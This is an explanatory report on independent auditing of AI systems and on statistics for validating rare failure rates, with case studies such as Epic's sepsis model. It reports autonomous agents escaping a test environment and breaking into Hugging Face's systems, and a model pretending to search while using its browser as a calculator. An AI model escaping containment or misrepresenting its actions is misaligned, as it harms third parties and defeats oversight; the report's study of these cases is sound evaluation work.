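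Brundage and colleagues include word probabilities and the LLM's written reasoning in the "black-box" access for level 1, whereas Goyal and colleagues count word probabilities as going beyond black-box access. Because the label's meaning varies, a report should list what the auditor received.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the proposal would sensibly have the auditor count the refusal against it, as auditors do in finance. Kim and colleagues' grade for inadequate access records the gap without counting it against the company. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have both experience of the field and a stake in its growth.

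### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access can let outsiders infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train a rival on its outputs or find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Privacy law and export controls can restrict what a company may share. Companies may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry information from one to another.

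These are good reasons not to publish weights or training methods, but weaker reasons for refusing to let an auditor inspect them on the premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on monitored company devices, sign confidentiality agreements and divide the material so that few people see all of it. Companies already use similar methods before a merger, when each side needs to examine a competitor's secrets.

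Redaction is harder to resolve because the company decides what is confidential, and a reader cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something that would embarrass the company.

### Outside assessors in 2026

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot that METR ran in those months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer.

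Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation, and the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. Apollo Research argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

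In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The table compares the investigation with three arrangements that followed. Its details of METR's work come from *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Its details of Transluce's work come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

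| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Six days | Announced in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Scoped access to training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and documents |
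| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo may explain its conditions and limitations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access of the four, but METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can still be missing from a published report. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it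 could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but also concludes that the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

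The pilots' short length is also a weakness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. Transluce can take disputes to its contact at OpenAI, and then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its pilot is a single six-week assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

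Money is less of a problem here than in ordinary commercial validation. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a similar arrangement for METR's own risk assessments. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decide every request for further access. Even without a fee, an assessor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to press hard. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make such pressure easier to notice.

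The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. Transluce will have access to at least one such model and will give its complete findings to the board committee. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the committee will learn of it, but Transluce can tell the public only whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

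## How many tests a claim about failure rates needs

However much access a validator gets, it can run only a limited number of tests, and customers may use the system thousands of times more often. Suppose an LLM passes all 1,000 of its test conversations. It could still fail in one conversation in 2,000, since an LLM with that failure rate has a 61% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. At that rate, it would fail about 500 times in a million conversations with customers. To estimate how high the failure rate could be given the test results, the validator calculates a confidence bound. This is an upper limit produced by a method that, if the testing were repeated many times, would give a limit at or above the true rate in a stated share of the repetitions.

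### The bound after a clean run

Suppose each test fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The LLM then passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests with that probability multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

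The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---:|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

The 95% means that if validators applied this method to many systems, the limit would be too low for at most 5% of them. The chance that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the validator had reason to believe before testing, so it may not be 95%.

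The numbers in the table are also minimums, because they apply only if the model passes every test. An LLM with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit in a claim of "below 0.1%", still has a 78% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories for a certificate that supports an insurance policy. It does not report how many tests they failed. Even if they failed none, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be about 0.05%. If the tests were also spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and the upper limit for any one category would be about 0.7%.

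A failure rate of about 0.05% would mean about 510 failures in a million conversations like the tests, and a rate of about 0.7% in a single category would mean about 7,200 failures in a million conversations of that category. These are the highest rates that would still be plausible after a run with no failures, and the true rates could be far lower. ElevenLabs describes the certification tests as adversarial simulations, so an ordinary customer's call may well be easier to handle.

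### When some tests fail

With failures in the results, validators can use the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For *x* failures in *n* tests, its upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would have that probability:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025$$

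Three failures in 3,000 tests give an observed rate of 0.1% and a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures. When no test fails, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to fail.

The two-sided 95% interval allows for error at both ends, so its upper limit after a run with no failures is about 3.7/*n* rather than 3/*n*. Reports should therefore state which kind of limit they use and at what confidence level. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a two-sided 99% interval, so its upper limit after a million runs without a failure was 0.00053%, or 5.3/*n*.

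A claim that a rate is below some value needs only the one-sided limit. The table shows how that limit would change if ElevenLabs' agents had failed some of their 5,835 tests.

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Failures per million at that limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.05% | 510 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 810 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 1,330 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.29% | 2,900 |

### What breaks the bound

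All these limits assume independent tests. Validators often produce thousands of prompts by filling in templates with different names and amounts, and an LLM that handles one version correctly will probably handle the next one too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent tests that would provide the same amount of information. For 5,000 clean tests from 250 templates, *m* is 20.

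| Correlation *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,724 | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 476 | 0.63% |
| 1 | 20 | 250 | 1.19% |

A clean run gives no information about *ρ*, because every result is the same. The validator has to take a value from earlier tests or assume one. If the prompts did not come from known templates, the validator also has to decide which ones are near-duplicates. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* proposes grouping prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.

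Kim, Gu and colleagues found that failures clustered strongly even within a template. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A validator that tested no versions with 2/7 would have missed most of that problem's failures, however many other versions it ran. Clustering may be somewhat weaker in practice, because the researchers took a majority vote over repeated answers, which removes many random errors.

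A 95% limit can be wrong 5% of the time, so when a validator tests 14 independent categories, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach 51%. To be 95% confident in all 14 limits together, the validator can divide the 5% equally among them. In the ElevenLabs example, this raises the limit for each category from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

A developer can also repeat the whole validation until the model passes by chance. An LLM with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but over 20 attempts with fresh tests, the chance that it passes at least once is 64%. If the developer publishes only that run, the bound is not valid. Fixing a failure and then passing the same tests is also weak evidence, because the fix may work only on those prompts or may cause a new failure elsewhere.

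No formula corrects for use outside the test distribution. Suppose a test run with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.1%, but one conversation in ten in use is in a language that the validator did not test. The results place no limit on failures in those conversations, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.1%.

### One benchmark or all similar questions

Validators also repeat individual prompts to see how much an LLM's answers vary. Ten runs of 500 prompts produce 5,000 results but still cover only 500 questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that how much the repeats help depends on what the validator wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their work in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

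*Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, while *generalised accuracy* is performance on all the questions of that kind that the set might have included. Suppose an LLM always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. But another 100 questions could have been harder or easier, so the usual 95% interval for its generalised accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%. A buyer almost always needs generalised accuracy, because customers will ask different questions from the validator's.

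Evaluators often calculate a simple average and a standard error without stating whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on all questions of that kind (generalised accuracy). According to NIST's *New Report*, the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of LLMs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a vendor could truthfully report beating a rival on a benchmark without having shown that its LLM is better at that kind of question.

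Keller and colleagues' preferred method is a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability *p* that LLM *j* answers question *i* correctly depends on the LLM's ability *a* and the question's easiness *b*:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

An LLM with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an average question (*b* = 0) correctly and a 50% chance of answering a hard one (*b* = −2) correctly. The statistical model treats the questions as a random sample from a population whose difficulty follows a bell curve. If that assumption is roughly right, the model can estimate generalised accuracy more precisely than a simple average can.

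The researchers tried this on 22 LLMs and three benchmarks, and the mixed model gave similar accuracy estimates with narrower intervals. It also separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The LLMs they compared scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems. On the table problems, their answers to a repeated question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A validator with a limited budget therefore gains more from adding new questions on the table problems and from repeating runs on the logic problems.

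On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for LLMs. Human judgement may therefore be a poor guide to which test cases are hard. But the mixed model needs data on failures, so it is of little use after a test run with no failures. Generalised accuracy also still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

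### Why testing cannot reach very high reliability

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with aircraft software, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, just one of the critical systems in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of causing such a failure over 30 years.

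In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could test for less time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and found that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

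Debugging has diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first, so later testing has mostly rare ones left to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

They also asked what a clean run should lead someone to expect if they have no prior knowledge of the system. After a failure-free period *t*₀, the probability of surviving a further period *t* is

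$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Without prior evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has only a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. If the same reasoning applies to conversations, a model that has handled 5,835 without a failure has about a 0.6% chance of handling the next million without one. Good prior evidence could justify more optimism, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's record could supply enough. Starting from ignorance, ten successful products in a row would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, far below the confidence that an aircraft needs.

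*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

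*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar studies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock derived the 275 million miles from the binomial distribution, so the criticism does not affect that figure. They used the normal distribution for the 8.8 billion, but assumed 96 deaths, which is enough for a reasonable approximation. The paper may be more useful to validators for its point that injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could show an acceptable injury rate. A validator can likewise measure a frequent, less serious failure with far fewer tests, but the result does not put an upper limit on the rate of the serious one.

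LLMs are in some ways easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their result, for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in testing. If such a system handled one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. LLMs receive inputs far more often than that, but a validator can run thousands of conversations at once. If each conversation cost five cents to run and grade, testing for a one-in-a-million failure rate would cost $150,000, which a large vendor could afford. Testing for one in a billion would cost $150 million.

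The harder task is finding three million conversations that differ from one another and are typical of real use. The grader would also need to be extremely accurate, because wrongly failing even one good answer in 10,000 would produce 300 false failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

The main reply to this pessimism is that a validator can measure how close an LLM comes to failing instead of waiting for it to fail. An LLM may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that it complies the request's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each request in a small test set, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

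Suppose the top 1% of requests succeed with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% with at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as requests become ten times rarer. The method assumes that it will keep falling by a quarter with each further tenfold step, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst request among 100,000 would then succeed about 2% of the time, though nobody has tested it. Jones and colleagues justify this pattern with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums.

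They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors are the dangerous ones because they make a system look safer than it is.

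For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires access to the LLM's word probabilities. A validator with only black-box access would have to send each request hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, and their forecasts were still accurate.

The method therefore needs far fewer tests, but it relies on the pattern continuing beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the pattern over at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the small and large sets from the same source. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so a forecast has no confidence bound, and a validator could not use it to certify that a rate is below a limit. It is better suited to warning a developer that a model with no failures in testing probably still has a problem.

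Kim, Gu and colleagues keep the confidence interval with importance sampling. They test failure-prone inputs more often, then give those results less weight to compensate. If a kind of input makes up 1% of the test distribution but half of the tests, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, this gave an equally narrow interval with 156 times fewer runs, but most reductions were between one and 20 times.

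The program has to find some failures before it can focus its sampling on inputs likely to cause them. If it finds none, it keeps sampling evenly, and the validator has to rely on the rule of three. The method also needs a complete description of the possible inputs, which is available for a mathematics template but not for everything a customer might ask.

Other researchers use splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million failure could be reached by taking the worst tenth of cases, then the worst tenth of those, for six stages in total. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations of small models with one to four layers. They estimated the chance that a model would produce a particular word or word fragment, where that chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a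 billion. Older methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while another older method tended to overestimate. Splitting was often more accurate, but it needs white-box access.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) showed that splitting can work without internal access, on 12 LLMs including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 tests. But the researchers used a random procedure to assemble prompts from another LLM's vocabulary, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different LLM for this. They warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. They measured excessive length and repetition, which come in degrees. Splitting is harder to apply to a wrong statement about a mortgage, because there may be no way to score how close a correct answer came to being wrong.

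In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was too low by a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

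An outside validator would not normally have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

Replaying old conversations with a new model makes tests more like real use, but rare failures are still easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Replays may also miss problems that arise only when the new model has tools its predecessor lacked.

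## Testing predictive models on new data

Validators avoid much of this difficulty with predictive models, because the outcomes these models forecast are usually common enough to count. But a model can rank people well and still give them the wrong probabilities and raise mostly false alarms, so the validator has to measure ranking, probabilities and false alarms separately.

### Ranking, calibration and alerts

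The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Goyal and colleagues also used to score their lie detectors. For a risk model, it measures how often a person who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who did not. The curve plots the share of real cases the model catches against the share of other people it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. AUROC therefore doesn't depend on any one threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing studies. But hospitals and banks have to pick a threshold, so Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, warn that AUROC gives an incomplete picture of how a model performs in use.

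AUROC also does not measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. If a credit model halved every applicant's predicted risk of default, the order of the applicants and the AUROC would stay the same, but a lender that set interest rates from those forecasts would charge far too little. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal the error. A simple measure is the ratio of observed to expected outcomes. For the borrowers in the opening example, 600 defaults against a forecast of 300 would give a ratio of 2.

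*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of prediction models for joint replacement, describes four levels of calibration. *Mean* calibration requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome, so a model that gave every patient a 5% risk would achieve it in any hospital where 5% fell ill. *Weak* calibration also requires α = 0 and β = 1 when the validator fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

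where *p̂* is the forecast and *p* the actual risk. A β below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. *Moderate* calibration requires that 20% of the people with a forecast of 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other forecast. *Strong* calibration requires this for every combination of characteristics, which is practically impossible to check. Several studies in the review showed only mean calibration but described it in terms that fit a higher level.

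The validator measures sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) at the alert threshold in use. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who trigger an alert, and PPV is the share of alerts that are for people with the condition. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who do not trigger an alert.

### The same model at a lower base rate

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Hospital A uses it on patients of whom 20% have the condition, and Hospital B uses it on patients of whom only 2% do. The PPV depends on this base rate, *π*:

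$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 2,000 | 200 |
| True alerts | 1,600 | 160 |
| False alerts | 800 | 980 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The AUROC figure is based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width among sick and well patients. It is the same at both hospitals because it measures how often a sick patient scores higher than a well one, which doesn't depend on how many patients are sick. But two-thirds of alerts are correct at Hospital A, compared with one in seven at Hospital B.

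The move also ruins the model's calibration. Suppose a score is four times as common among sick patients as among well ones. At Hospital A, where there is one sick patient for every four well ones, that score means a 50% risk. At Hospital B, where there is one for every 49, it means 7.5%. Overall accuracy would not help a buyer notice this. The model classifies 90% of Hospital B's patients correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes this problem in screening for rare conditions.

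### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and told customers its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

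In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The test was independent of the developer but not strictly third-party, because the hospital was an Epic customer. The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so sampling error could not explain the gap. The table shows the results at the alert threshold, a score of 6.

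| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Staff who checked each flagged patient once would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had rechecked patients at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

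Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis. Of the 1,709 that the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that the question it addressed was of little clinical use.

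*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a follow-up study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model had apparently learned to rely in part on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

Epic correctly objected that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false positives. But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it did miss, and the threshold does not affect AUROC.

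This kind of validation is best at catching overstated claims, since it needs only the model's scores and a record of outcomes. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. In a single study, its results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Epic's end-of-life score also performed worse than reported, with an AUROC of 0.76 rather than 0.89, but its deterioration score came within 0.01 of Epic's figure.

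### The current version

Most of those results concern older models, as an Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya. In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

An emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one. Larger tests followed in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation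 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local training. All the figures below use Sepsis-3, a research definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection.

| | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Trained on local records | Yes | Yes | No |
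| Staff saw the alerts | Yes | No | No |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUROC per prediction | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |
| PPV per encounter, at about 60% sensitivity | 13–26% | 20% | 14.5% |

These results are in line with or better than Epic's own figures for the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site and threshold. Most of its alerts are still false, however. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

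Their sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions of sepsis, and their results show the base-rate effect in real data. AUROC was highest (0.94) for the definition Medicare uses in quality reporting, compared with 0.89 for Sepsis-3. But only 1.2% of encounters met the Medicare definition, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3, and the PPV was lower (6.8% compared with 11.4%) at the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

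AUROC can also look high because the test includes many easy cases. About two-thirds of the encounters in this study were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC was only 0.75. Calibration was poor too. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was five percentage points, larger than the 2.9 points that would result from giving every patient a risk of zero.

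Tuttle and colleagues explain why the per-encounter figures may overstate the performance of a model that updates every 15 minutes. For patients with sepsis, their per-encounter analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. This excluded false alarms earlier in the stays of patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. When the researchers judged each prediction by what happened in the next eight hours, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, reduced AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

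### Later periods and drift

If a validator splits one year's records at random, the test cases share that year's economy, treatments and coding habits with the training cases. Back-testing on a later period is harder and more realistic. Dutta and colleagues, for example, trained a model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024.

A fair back-test gives the model only the information that was available at the time of each forecast. A credit file that a bureau corrected six months later, or a diagnosis that staff entered at discharge, would give the model part of the answer. Testers must also wait for the outcomes. To test forecasts of default within a year, a bank needs loans that are at least a year old, so even its newest results cover only people who applied at least a year ago.

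Drift is a change over time in the people a model scores or in how their characteristics relate to the outcome. Credit-risk teams often track it with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of scores in two periods:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here *e* is the share of people in score band *i* during the reference period, and *a* is the share in that band now. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift.

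The original sepsis model offers an example. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9.4% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 20.5% three weeks after. With just two bands, alert and no alert, the PSI is

$$(0.205-0.094)\ln\frac{0.205}{0.094} + (0.795-0.906)\ln\frac{0.795}{0.906} \approx 0.10$$

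Alerts per patient had more than doubled, yet this PSI only just reaches the level that would prompt a closer look. Using more bands would give the same PSI or a higher one, so a report should state how many were used. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, without waiting for a statistic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

The PSI can give an early warning because it doesn't require outcomes, but it cannot show whether the model has become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Conversely, if a recession makes the same borrowers more likely to default, their scores may stay the same while the forecasts become far too low. Detecting this requires outcomes. Dutta and colleagues recalculated AUROC every week for nearly six months and found no drift.

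### When the label stands for the wrong thing

All these tests treat the recorded outcome as the truth. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for the sickest patients, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a back-test against cost would have shown little wrong.

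Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

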